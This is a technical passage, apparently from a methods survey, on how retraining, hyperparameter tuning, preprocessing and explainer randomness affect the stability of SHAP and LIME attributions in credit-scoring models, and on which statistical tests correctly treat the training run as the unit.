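Retuning in every run measures the stability of the whole procedure, including the choice of hyperparameters. Suppose half of all tuning rounds choose shallow trees, which give an applicant's income an average attribution of 8 points with a standard deviation of 1 across runs. The other half choose deep trees, with an average of 5 points and a standard deviation of 2. An experiment that tunes once will report a standard deviation of 1 or 2, depending on luck. With retuning, the variance is the average variance within each setting plus the variance between the two averages:

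$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2}{2} + 1.5^2 = 4.75$$

The standard deviation is therefore 2.2, higher than with either setting alone. This is the right figure for a lender that retunes whenever it retrains, but it overstates the instability for a lender that retrains without retuning.

The main objection to retuning is the computation it takes. For XGBoost, one tuning round trains 48 × 5 = 240 models, so 25 runs require 265 models with a single tuning round and 6,025 with retuning for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues had the same problem with neural networks, where 100 runs took 1,070 hours with retuning and 21 hours with a single tuning round.

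They also worked out what the cheaper method loses when the aim is to estimate average accuracy. Runs that share hyperparameters tend to be good or bad together. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run and $\rho$ the correlation between runs, the variance of the average over $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. If $\rho = 0.1$, 25 runs give about the same precision as seven independent runs, and no number of runs gives more precision than ten independent ones.

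In their five tasks, tuning once and varying only the starting weights was equivalent to at most about two runs with full retuning. Varying everything except the hyperparameters was equivalent to between 2 and 100 such runs, depending on the task, so they recommend this approach when retuning takes too much compute. The formula also applies to an average attribution, but $\rho$ may differ between attributions and accuracy.

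More recent evidence on XGBoost suggests that hyperparameters matter for some datasets and hardly at all for others. Caraker and colleagues tested eight datasets with three configurations: 50 trees of depth 4, 100 trees of depth 8, and 200 trees of depth 2 with a higher learning rate. Four datasets had unstable pairs under all three configurations, two under none, and two under only some. Tuning cannot do much when features are nearly interchangeable. In simulated data of this kind, the average flip rate was at least 38.7% for all 27 configurations they tried, and changing the number of trees, the most influential setting, moved it by only about two percentage points.

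A reasonable compromise is to tune five times on different samples and make five runs with each resulting set of hyperparameters. For XGBoost, this takes 1,225 models, about a fifth as many as full retuning. The spread within each group of five runs shows the instability with fixed hyperparameters, and the differences between groups show how much tuning adds. This second estimate is rough with only five groups, but it can't be made from a single tuning round.

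Whichever option one chooses, tuning must not use the test applicants' data. Hwang and colleagues also run their grid search only on the training data.

### Preprocessing and one-hot columns

Most models need numerical inputs. One-hot encoding converts a categorical feature, such as housing status, into numbers by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. In their accuracy experiment, Ballegeer and colleagues one-hot encode categorical features and standardize numerical features using the mean and standard deviation of the training data.

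One-hot encoding can create instability that means nothing to the applicant. Suppose housing status is either "owns" or "rents". The two columns carry the same information, since one is always 1 minus the other, and a decision tree can use either. For an applicant who rents, two runs might give these SHAP attributions in percentage points:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owns | +5 | 0 |
| Rents | 0 | +5 |
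| Housing status (sum) | +5 | +5 |

The columns have swapped places, but in both runs renting raises the predicted risk by 5 points. Summing the columns of each categorical feature before ranking removes the false change. The sum must use signed attributions, with absolute values taken only afterwards. If the attributions are +6 and −4, housing status contributes 2 points, but adding their absolute values would give 10.

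Summing also keeps the feature count at the number a reader would recognize. A dataset with nine numerical features and one categorical feature with eleven values has 20 columns but only ten features, and rank metrics depend on the number of features. Ballegeer and colleagues do not say in the main text whether they sum the columns.

Summing the values for a category's encoded columns works for SHAP's contributions but not for LIME's slopes. The slope for "rents" describes switching that column on while "owns" stays as it is, which is impossible for a real applicant. It is better to give LIME the original category and do the encoding inside the function that calls the model. LIME can then change housing status as a whole, and its coefficient describes the effect of having the applicant's own status rather than another. The same approach works for SHAP, although its result can differ from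 the sum when features interact. Every run should use the same approach.

The list of categories must also stay the same. A category with only three rows in the data is missing from about 5% of bootstrap samples, and the encoded table then has one fewer column. Taking the list from the full training data before resampling avoids this.

Standardizing the features separately in each run creates another problem for LIME, because each coefficient then measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the feature. If a few very high incomes raise the standard deviation of income by 10% in one sample, the coefficient also rises by about 10%, even if the retrained model makes the same predictions. Dividing each coefficient by the run's standard deviation and multiplying it by a fixed one puts all runs on the same scale. SHAP values are already in the units of the prediction and need no correction.

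### Accuracy in every run

Stability figures are hard to interpret without the models' accuracy. If some of the 25 models are poor, the explanations may vary because those models learned little, and a lender would never have used them. Instability is harder to attribute to poor models when all 25 are about equally accurate. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, for example, the top five features often differed between model types even though their test accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

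Ballegeer and colleagues report accuracy from a separate experiment on data with the original default rates. It uses nested cross-validation, which tunes models in an inner loop and scores them in an outer one. This compares the eight models fairly but does not measure the accuracy of the models that SHAP and LIME explained at other default rates. A model trained on seven defaulters could be barely better than guessing, and if so, unstable explanations would be unsurprising.

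The 300 test applicants are too few to measure accuracy well. Only 20 of them defaulted, so with an AUC of about 0.85, its standard error is roughly 0.05. Where the data allow, one should set aside several thousand rows to measure accuracy and explain 300 of them. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Their level changes with the default rate, so the report should also include the average predicted risk and a measure of its error.

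An analyst may want to leave out runs with poor accuracy, as a lender would. The analyst has to set the rule for excluding runs before anyone looks at the explanations, and should report the results both with and without those runs.

### A protocol to reuse

The version below keeps the structure of Ballegeer and colleagues' algorithm, with the changes suggested above. The input is a table of past loans with a known outcome for each.

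1. Before training anything, write down the models, default rates, metrics, number of top features and any threshold below which an attribution counts as zero.
2. Set aside a stratified test set, as large as the data allow. Choose 300 of its rows to explain, and keep them for every model and run.
3. Fix the list of categories for each feature, using the remaining rows.
4. For each default rate, draw 25 training samples of equal size. Draw defaulters and non-defaulters separately, with replacement. Save the row numbers, and give every model the same samples.
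5. Draw five more samples for tuning. Choose hyperparameters on each by 5-fold cross-validation, with all copies of a row in the same part and the preprocessing fitted afresh on the four training parts.
6. Use each of the five sets of hyperparameters for five of the 25 runs. If the question concerns fixed settings only, tune on one extra sample and use the result for all 25.
7. In each run, fit the preprocessing to the training sample, apply it to the test set, and train the model with a recorded seed.
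8. Record the AUC, the average predicted risk and the mean squared error of the predicted risks on the full test set.
9. Explain the 300 rows on the same output scale in every run. Record the background data and the explainer's seed, which the experiment also has to control.
10. For SHAP, add up the signed attributions of each category's columns. For LIME, explain the original categories and convert the coefficients to fixed units.
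11. Save one signed attribution for each run, applicant and feature. Take absolute values and ranks only when a metric needs them.
12. Calculate each metric for each applicant over the 25 runs, then report its median and spread over the 300 applicants, next to the accuracy of the runs and the hyperparameters they used.

Saving the signed attributions and the row numbers lets one calculate other metrics later without training the models again. It also lets one check whether pairs of runs whose training samples share more defaulters have explanations that agree more. If agreement rises steeply with the overlap, the stability figures depend heavily on the resampling scheme.

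## Separating the model's variation from the explainer's

In the credit protocol, each run trains a new model and explains every applicant once. Suppose income contributes 8 points to an applicant's risk in one run and 5 in the next. The new model may give income less weight. But SHAP may also have sampled different subsets of features, or compared the applicant with different people because the background data changed. LIME generates new altered copies of the applicant's row every time. An analyst cannot tell these causes apart with only one explanation per run. Running the explainer several times on each trained model separates the variation caused by retraining from the variation caused by the explainer.

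### Splitting the variance

Let $\phi_{jr}$ be an applicant's attribution for one feature when the explainer runs for the $r$-th time on model $j$. If every repeat uses a fresh random seed, the variance of a single explanation has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\phi_{jr}) = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{explainer}}$$

The explainer's contribution is the variance between repeated explanations of the same model, averaged over models. The model's contribution is the variance between models that would remain if each model's explanations were averaged over infinitely many repeats. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) makes the same distinction between the uncertainty in explaining a fixed model and the extra uncertainty from refitting it.

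To estimate both parts, one runs the explainer $R$ times on each model. The average variance within models, $s^2_{\text{within}}$, estimates the explainer part. The variance of the model averages, $s^2_{\text{means}}$, is too high for the model part, because an average of $R$ repeats still contains $1/R$ of the explainer's variance. Subtracting that gives

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = s^2_{\text{means}} - \frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{R}$$

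Here are an applicant's income attributions from three models with three repeats each, in percentage points:

| Model | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 | Repeat 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The explainer's variance is 2, the average of the last column. The means have a variance of 4, so the model's variance is $4 - 2/3 = 3.33$. The total is 5.33, and the explainer accounts for 38% of it. An experiment with one explanation per model would estimate the total variation, a standard deviation of 2.3 points, rather than the 1.8 points due to the models alone.

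The subtraction can give a negative number if the models barely differ. Setting each applicant's negative estimate to zero would make the average model part too high, so it is better to average over applicants first. Two repeats per model are usually enough, since 25 models then give 25 separate measurements of the noise in each attribution.

Averaging ten explainer runs on each model cuts the explainer's variance to a tenth but leaves the variance from retraining unchanged, so it helps most when the explainer accounts for most of the total.

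Rank metrics do not split into a sum like this, but one can calculate them separately for pairs of repeats on the same model and for pairs from different models. If the top-3 overlap is 0.95 on the same model and 0.6 across models, most of the disagreement comes from retraining.

### Repeated LIME calls

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) began such checks in credit scoring with *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. They ran LIME repeatedly on one model and one applicant, and proposed two stability indices, both ranging from 0 to 100.

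The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently LIME selects the same features across repeated calls. It is the percentage of selected features that two calls share, averaged over all pairs of calls. If three calls select {debt, income, age}, {debt, income, savings} and {debt, income, age}, the pairs score 2/3, 1 and 2/3, and the VSI is 78. If LIME keeps all the features, the VSI is always 100.

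The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how well the coefficients of the selected features agree across repeated calls. Each call gives a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient. The index is the share of pairs of calls whose intervals overlap, averaged over features.

Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that coefficients are reliable, although Visani and colleagues interpret a high CSI as a sign of reliability. Two intervals with equal standard errors fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than 3.92 standard errors. If the standard errors are correct, chance alone produces a gap that large in about 0.6% of pairs, however large the errors are. LIME could therefore generate too few copies, give very different coefficients each time, and still get a CSI near 100 because its intervals are wide. The index falls mainly when coefficients vary more than the standard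 error formula predicts. The standard deviation of the coefficients across calls is easier to interpret.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a gradient boosting model with 20 features, trained on loans from several Italian lenders. They called LIME ten times and kept seven features. For the same applicant, both indices were high with one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, but a poor choice made the explanations unstable.

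LIME's noise also depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) calculated LIME's VSI on several datasets for a neural network and for XGBoost. The two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.43, so LIME's noise on one type of model is a poor predictor of its noise on another.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found LIME much noisier than SHAP. It used one random forest, trained on US census data to predict income, and reran both explainers for the same 120 people. Between repeats, the median change in the attribution for age was 6.8 times as large for LIME as for SHAP. The raw attributions have different units, but the change was still 5.1 times as large when measured as a share of each explanation's total absolute attribution. The median Spearman correlation between repeats was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP, and the top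 three features typically stayed the same for both.

Part of this gap arises because SHAP used about 60,000 model evaluations per explanation (1,500 feature subsets with 40 background rows each), while LIME used 5,000. Sampling noise usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so with equal numbers of evaluations the ratio of 5.1 might shrink to about 1.5. The SHAP repeats also seem to have used the same 40 background rows, which would leave out an important source of noise.

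In the same experiment, rerunning LIME changed the ranking more than binning a feature did (a correlation of 0.944, against at least 0.986). But the comparisons before and after binning shared a seed, while the reruns used different seeds. A retraining study that used one explainer seed for every model, then compared the result with repeats under different seeds, could understate the effect of retraining.

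### Which part is larger

Hwang and colleagues compare the two sources of variation in SHAP explanations with a "dual-seed protocol". One seed controls training and model selection, and the other controls which 100 training rows serve as background data. They vary the model seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then the explainer seed with the model fixed, using five seeds each time.

On the two small datasets, German Credit (988 rows) and Diabetes (392 rows), changing the model generally caused more disagreement between explanations than changing the explainer seed, with exceptions for some model types. The opposite was true on the two large datasets, which have about 45,000 rows each.

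A linear model suggests why. With random background rows, the attribution is $w(x - \bar b)$, where $w$ is the weight, $x$ the applicant's value and $\bar b$ the average of the background rows. Suppose the weight of the debt ratio averages 9 points and has a standard deviation of 1 across retrained models. If the debt ratio itself has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 background rows has a standard deviation of 0.1. The explainer part of the variance is then $(9^2+1^2)/100 = 0.82$ for every applicant. The model part depends on how far the applicant is from the average:

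| Distance from average | Model part | Explainer part | Explainer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 3 | 9 | 0.82 | 8% |

With 100 times as much training data, the weight's standard deviation would fall to about 0.1, and the model part in the middle row would fall to 0.01. The explainer part would stay at 0.81 because the background would still have only 100 rows. The pattern that Hwang and colleagues found may therefore come largely from using the same background size for every dataset. They do not claim that dataset size itself is the cause.

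Their design covers only one row and one column of the grid formed by the five models and five backgrounds. A full factorial experiment would cover every combination, which takes 25 explanations per applicant. Because the design measures explainer noise on only one trained model, it cannot show whether other models are harder to explain consistently. Changing the model seed also leaves the training data unchanged, so the model's part of the variation would probably be larger in a study that resamples the data.

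The explainer seed did not control which feature subsets SHAP sampled, either. This made no difference for the three datasets with at most ten features, because SHAP used every subset. But German Credit has 16 features, and SHAP used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets. When Hwang and colleagues used the whole training set as background, the disagreement between repeats on Diabetes rounded to zero. On German Credit, the top three features still changed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two neural networks. Since the background was the same every time, subset sampling is the likely cause.

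Averages can also hide applicants with very noisy explanations. For "Alice", the German Credit applicant from the opening section, the attribution for credit amount ranged from 1.8 to 8.8 percentage points over five repeats, and its rank ranged from first to sixth. None of her features was in the top three in four or more of the repeats, while the median applicant in the dataset had three features that were.

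Caraker and colleagues ran a similar control on the breast cancer dataset, which has only 569 rows. They trained one neural network and ran SHAP on it 20 times with different background rows, then compared the results with those from 20 retrained networks. As before, a pair counts as unstable if its flip rate exceeds 10%.

| What changed | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 background rows, same network | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
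| 200 background rows, same network | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| The network | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

The order of two highly correlated features, worst perimeter and worst area, never changed between SHAP repeats but had a flip rate of 40% across networks. Most of the instability therefore came from the models, as one would expect on a small dataset. Caraker and colleagues report a ratio of about 8 to 1, but this compares the numbers of unstable pairs (380 to 47), not variances. Their general set-up gives each model its own test rows, which may account for some of the 87%. The rankings are also global, so the result may not hold for individual applicants, especially those near the average.

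### Refitting the explainer or fixing the background

More background rows reduce the noise. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained one neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained it with 100 random backgrounds of each size. The variance of the attribution for age, summed over patients, was 153 with 100 rows, 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 rows cut the variance of each of the 21 variables by a factor of 5 to 23; in the linear example, the factor would be 10. The exact order of the global ranking still changed between backgrounds of 1,000 rows, mostly in the middle of the list.

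Hwang and colleagues found that, for a transformer network on Give Me Some Credit, the share of comparisons in which the top three features changed fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. The computation SHAP requires grows in proportion to the number of rows.

Researchers running a retraining study also have to decide whether to change the background from run to run. Ballegeer and colleagues fit SHAP and LIME to each run's training sample, which measures how much an applicant's explanation would change if the lender refitted the model and the explainer together. Using one fixed background for all runs measures how much the model's treatment of the applicant changed relative to the same comparison group.

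The two quantities can differ a lot. In the earlier example of an applicant 0.02 standard deviations above the average debt ratio, the weight was 9 in every run, but the attribution went from 0.45 to −0.27 because the background average moved. With a fixed background, the attribution would not have changed.

Refitting the explainer also changes the attributions when a study compares samples with different default rates, even if the model is identical. Suppose defaulters have an average debt ratio of 1 and other borrowers an average of 0. The background average is then 0.01 in a sample with 1% defaulters and 0.30 in a sample with 30%. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and a weight of 9, the attribution falls from 4.4 points with the first background to 1.8 with the second. The lower mean attribution also raises the coefficient of variation. A fixed background with the original default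 rate avoids this problem.

LIME generates its altered copies from the averages, standard deviations and category frequencies of the training data, rather than from background rows. One can hold these statistics constant in the same way.

An analyst with enough computing time can explain each trained model twice, once with its own training sample as the background and once with a fixed background. The difference in variation between the two sets of explanations shows how much the changing background adds. The fixed background needs to be large, because the sampling error in a small one is repeated in every run. If the average debt ratio in 100 fixed rows is off by 0.1, the debt ratio's attribution is off by about 0.9 points in every run, so comparing runs won't reveal the error.

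Hwang and colleagues found a clear case of this with K-Means, which groups the training rows into clusters and represents each cluster by one typical row. Using 100 such rows as the background made SHAP highly repeatable, but the explanations were far from those produced with the full training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, their average Euclidean distance from the full-background explanations was 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for random rows. The top three features differed from the full-background top three in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. The decision tree gives the most reliable comparison, because some of the neural networks gave slightly different predictions in the two sets of explanations. Its top three differed in 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random rows.

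A different background defines a different Shapley value, so the K-Means explanations are not necessarily wrong. But if a lender meant to compare applicants with its actual borrowers, these explanations would use a different comparison, and repeating SHAP would not reveal the mismatch.

### Exact methods for trees

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the TreeSHAP algorithm calculates SHAP values exactly for tree-based models, whereas general-purpose methods estimate them from samples. TreeSHAP therefore avoids the noise from sampling feature subsets, but whether it avoids all explainer noise depends on the version.

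The interventional version of TreeSHAP uses background data, and its documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows, according to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). If the analyst draws new rows each time, the attributions vary even for the same model. With a fixed background, all the variation comes from the models, so one explanation per model is enough.

The path-dependent version needs no background data. When a feature is unknown, it follows both branches of a split and weights them by how many training rows went each way. Those counts come from the run's own training sample, so each retraining in effect refits the background. The attributions also depend on how the tree arranges its splits. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs two trees that give the same prediction for every input but whose path-dependent attributions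 for one feature have opposite signs.

With path-dependent TreeSHAP, retraining can change an explanation even if the model's predictions stay the same, and rerunning the explainer will not detect this. Caraker and colleagues' published example code gives TreeSHAP no background data, which normally makes the SHAP software use the path-dependent version. Some of the flips between their XGBoost models may therefore reflect the arrangement of the trees. Re-explaining the saved models with the interventional version and a fixed background would show how many do.

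## How many runs are needed and when a difference is real

Even with a noise-free explainer, a retraining experiment produces many figures from few models. With 25 runs and 300 applicants, there are 7,500 explanations and 300 pairs of runs to compare, but only 25 trained models. If one model gives income too much weight, this affects its explanations for all 300 applicants and 24 of the 300 pairs. The runs are therefore the independent units, and an analyst who counts applicants or pairs as independent will be too confident in the results.

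Suppose half of the variation in agreement between pairs of runs comes from some runs agreeing unusually well or badly with all the others. The standard error of the average agreement is then 3.5 times what it would be if the 300 pairs were independent.

Reusing runs can even guarantee perfect agreement. Caraker and colleagues averaged feature importances over groups of models from a pool of 50 and checked how often the order of two features, worst perimeter and worst area, flipped. The flip rate was 30% for groups of 25 and 0% for groups of 50. But if no model appears twice in a group, the only possible group of 50 is the whole pool, so the order can't flip. Their estimate of the gap between the two features implies that independent groups of 50 would still get the order wrong about 14% of the time.

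### What the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests cover

Ballegeer and colleagues tested whether cost-sensitive models have less stable explanations than ordinary ones. At each default rate, they averaged each applicant's coefficient of variation (CoV) over the four ordinary model types and, separately, over the four cost-sensitive types. They compared the two sets of 300 scores with a two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. They report p-values below 0.001 at every default rate on all four datasets. With 300 scores per set, a gap of 16 percentage points is enough to produce a p-value that low.

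These p-values account for chance in the selection of the 300 test applicants but not in the selection of the training samples, so they cannot show whether another 25 runs would give the same result.

A linear model shows how badly the test can fail. With a fixed background, an applicant's distance from the average is the same in every run, so it cancels out of the CoV and every applicant has the same score. Suppose two algorithms both have a true CoV of 0.10, but 25 runs happen to give 0.095 for one and 0.105 for the other. All 300 scores for the first are then below all 300 for the second, and the p-value is practically zero. The test would find a "significant" difference every time, even though the algorithms are equally stable.

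The scores in the credit study vary more between applicants than this, but the test has the same flaw. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) describes this flaw in another field, where resampling participants while keeping a classifier's scores fixed misses the variance from refitting the classifier and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also assumes that the two sets of scores come from different people, but here both sets come from the same 300 applicants.

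The difference that Ballegeer and colleagues found is probably real anyway. On each dataset, the CoV of SHAP was higher for the cost-sensitive models at all eight default rates. Each rate had its own training samples, so if the two groups were equally stable, there would be only a $2/2^8$, or 0.8%, chance of all eight comparisons pointing the same way. This is better evidence than the reported p-values because it comes from separate sets of runs.

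### Tests that treat the run as the unit

The most direct test is to repeat whole blocks of runs. Suppose an analyst trains both kinds of model in five separate blocks of 25 runs, and the average CoV is higher for the cost-sensitive models by 0.10, 0.04, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02. The mean difference is 0.07, with a standard error of 0.018. With five blocks, the 95% confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.12. This takes five times as much computation as the original experiment. Five blocks of five runs would need no more computation than the original, but each block's score would be much noisier.

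A jackknife needs no new models. It leaves out one run at a time and recalculates the stability score from the rest. If $\theta_{-j}$ is the score without run $j$, and $\bar\theta$ is the mean of these scores, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{J-1}{J}\sum_j (\theta_{-j} - \bar\theta)^2}$$

In the earlier five-feature example, the Spearman correlations between the three pairs of runs were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Leaving out one run leaves one pair, so these correlations are also the three jackknife scores. The jackknife standard error of their mean is 0.24, twice the 0.12 obtained by treating the pairs as independent. Two algorithms trained on the same samples can be compared by applying the jackknife to the difference between their scores, leaving out the same run from both. The jackknife is unreliable for scores that change in jumps, such as a median over runs.

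A permutation test estimates how large a difference in stability would arise by chance if the model labels made no difference. For each training sample, it randomly swaps the labels "ordinary" and "cost-sensitive", then recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. The labels for all 300 applicants in a run must be swapped together. But if one algorithm gives the debt ratio 9 points on average and the other gives it 5, swapping runs mixes the two levels and inflates the spread in both groups. Swapping the labels of whole blocks avoids this, because each block already has a single stability score. Five pairs of blocks allow only 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 6%, compared with 3% for six pairs.

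### Precision by number of runs

Ballegeer and colleagues chose 25 runs "to ensure stable estimates of the stability metrics" but did not report how precise those estimates are. For a normally distributed attribution, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $J$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{2(J-1)}$. The last column below shows how much larger one standard deviation must be than another, independent one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

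| Runs | Relative error | 95% interval for an estimate of 1 point | Ratio needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.60 to 2.87 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 24% | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 14% | 0.78 to 1.39 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.84 to 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 7% | 0.88 to 1.16 | 1.2 |

Five runs are enough to distinguish a very unstable attribution from a stable one, but little more. Averaging over features improves the precision if the features' errors are independent. Averaging over applicants may not help. In the linear model, for example, it doesn't, because every applicant's score has the same error.

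Estimating a flip rate takes even more runs. If two features keep the same order in all 25 runs, the true flip rate could still be as high as 11% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval).

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and called a dataset unstable if any correlated pair of features had a flip rate above 10%, which takes at least three flips. A pair whose true flip rate is exactly 10% has a 32% chance of three or more flips. They report this figure as the survey's power and therefore call their count of unstable datasets a conservative lower bound. However, the count could be too high if many datasets have many correlated pairs, because pairs with true rates below 10% can also flip three times. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of doing so, and among ten independent pairs with that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is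 54%.

### Runs that share a dataset

All the tests above compare runs from one dataset, so they leave out the luck of having that dataset. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied this problem for the accuracy of models trained on repeated random splits. Let $\delta$ be the variance of one run's result over fresh datasets, $\gamma$ the covariance between two runs that share a dataset, and $S^2$ the sample variance among $J$ such runs. Then

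$$\mathbb{E}[S^2] = \delta - \gamma$$

The variance among runs is too small by exactly the covariance between them. Runs with overlapping training data share some error in the same direction, which does not appear as a difference between them. Training more runs does not remove this shared error, just as with runs that share hyperparameters. In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, going beyond 15 runs added little statistical power.

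The usual formula for the variance of the mean is $S^2/J$. Their correction replaces it with

$$\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2$$

For 25 splits with 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing, the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.29, which makes the standard error 2.7 times as large.

Researchers have since applied the correction to feature importance. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) offers it for permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values increases a model's error. According to its developers, the resulting intervals have improved but imperfect coverage, and using the correction with other importance methods is experimental. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* also applies the correction to global SHAP importance. The correction can be too cautious, however. In *PAIR-CI* (2026), which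 tests for conditional independence in incomplete data, a different variance estimator gave 9 to 10 percentage points more power at moderate signal strength.

Nadeau and Bengio's correction does not suit the attributions of a fixed applicant. The exact factor is $1/J + \rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between runs. They could not estimate $\rho$ easily, so they assumed that a model's error on a row depends on the row and the size of the training set, but not on which rows the model trained on. That is reasonable for accuracy when the test rows change between runs, but in a retraining experiment the test applicants are fixed and the training rows vary. For a simple average, two 80% subsamples have a correlation of 0.8, which makes the exact factor 4.04, so the correction would understate the variance 14-fold. The shortfall is probably smaller for decision trees, because small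 changes in the data can change a tree a lot, which lowers the correlation.

Nadeau and Bengio's other method adapts better. One splits the dataset at random into two disjoint halves, trains a model on each, and takes half the squared difference between the two attributions. This estimates the variance between fresh datasets of half the size, so it will usually be too high for the full size, which is the safer direction. Nadeau and Bengio found that 5 to 10 repeated splits were enough for accuracy, which would mean training 10 to 20 models here.

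### How many runs it takes to certify an order

To tell which of two features is more important on average, we need enough runs to distinguish the average gap in their importance, $\Delta$, from zero. The gap has standard deviation $\sigma$ across runs, so its average over $J$ runs has standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{J}$. The number of runs needed is therefore proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, and a gap half as large requires four times as many runs.

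Caraker and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Any procedure that distinguishes a gap of zero from a gap of $\Delta$, and is wrong at most a third of the time in either case, needs at least

$$J \geq \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

trained models. The next table compares this bound with two more practical targets from the same paper. One is the number of runs after which the average importances have the right order with 95% probability ($2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$). The other is the number that gives a test at the 5% level a two-thirds chance of detecting the gap ($5.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$). All figures are rounded up, and the smallest are optimistic because they treat $\sigma$ as known.

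| Gap / standard deviation | Flip rate | Lower bound | Average in the right order | Gap detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44% | 6 | 121 | 254 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 1 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The first row corresponds to worst perimeter and worst area. The bound is too loose for planning, and Caraker and colleagues' proof supports a constant of 4/9, which would raise the figure of 6 to 20. Their proof covers only procedures that learn about the gap from the attributions of trained models, so it does not support their conclusion that no method can avoid this requirement, even one that uses gradients or the curvature of the loss. For a linear regression, textbook formulas give the gap between two coefficients and its standard error from a single fit.

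Detecting a gap also gives little assurance that a retrained model will preserve the order. With 254 runs, one would probably detect the gap in the first row, but a retrained model would still reverse the order 44% of the time.

### A significant gap is not a low flip rate

Caraker and colleagues recommend a Z-test for deciding whether the order of two features is stable:

$$Z = \frac{|\text{mean gap}|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{J}}$$

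They call the order stable if $Z$ is at least 1.96 and state that the flip rate is then at most about 2.5%. But $Z$ compares the average gap with its standard error, whereas the flip rate depends on how much individual models vary around that average. By their formula, the flip rate is about $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt{J})$, which equals 2.5% at $Z = 1.96$ only if $J = 1$. At the same $Z$, it is 19% with 5 models and 35% with 25. The 2.5% would be correct if the threshold of 1.96 applied to the gap divided by $\hat\sigma$, without the $\sqrt{J}$.

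| Runs | Flip rate at Z = 1.96 | Z for an estimated flip rate of 10% | Z for 95% confidence that it is at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 27% | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 25 | 35% | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 39% | 9.1 | 11.6 |

The last column assumes normally distributed gaps and allows for error in both the mean and the standard deviation. With a fixed threshold of 1.96, training more models makes the test easier to pass, because any nonzero gap eventually becomes significant.

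The breast cancer results fit this pattern. The Z-test flagged 47 pairs of features as unstable, and all 47 had flip rates above 10%. But it passed about 120 other pairs as stable even though their flip rates were also above 10%. Caraker and colleagues emphasize that $Z$ and the flip rate have a correlation of −0.89 in these data. That supports using $Z$ to rank pairs by stability, but not the test's threshold for calling a pair unstable.

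Five models may be too few to detect a substantial gap between two features, so a low $Z$ does not prove instability. A threshold of 1.96 is also too low for so few runs, even as a test of the average gap. If two features had no average difference, $Z$ would still exceed 1.96 about 12% of the time, rather than 5%.

### Ranking guarantees for a fixed model

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) offers guarantees for whole rankings of one trained model's features, but they cover only the sampling error in SHAP or LIME, not the variation from retraining. The procedure tests the top feature against all the others, then the second against those below it, and stops at the first failure. If the first $K$ features pass, their ranks are all correct with a probability of at least, say, 95%. Because the test accounts for the top feature having been selected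 for its high score, it needs no separate correction for the number of pairs.

With only two features, the procedure reduces to an ordinary two-sided test. Suppose SHAP gives the debt ratio 9 points and income 8, each with a sampling error of 0.3. The p-value is 0.02, so the order is verified for this model. But if retraining varies each attribution independently around these values with a standard deviation of 2 points, a retrained model has a 36% chance of reversing the order.

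More sampling can resolve any real gap within one model, but it does not reduce the variation from retraining. One could apply the procedure to averages over runs, but like the Z-test, it would then certify only the average order. The procedure also assumes that the errors of different features are independent, which is often false under retraining because when one correlated feature gains importance, another loses it.

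### Saving computation

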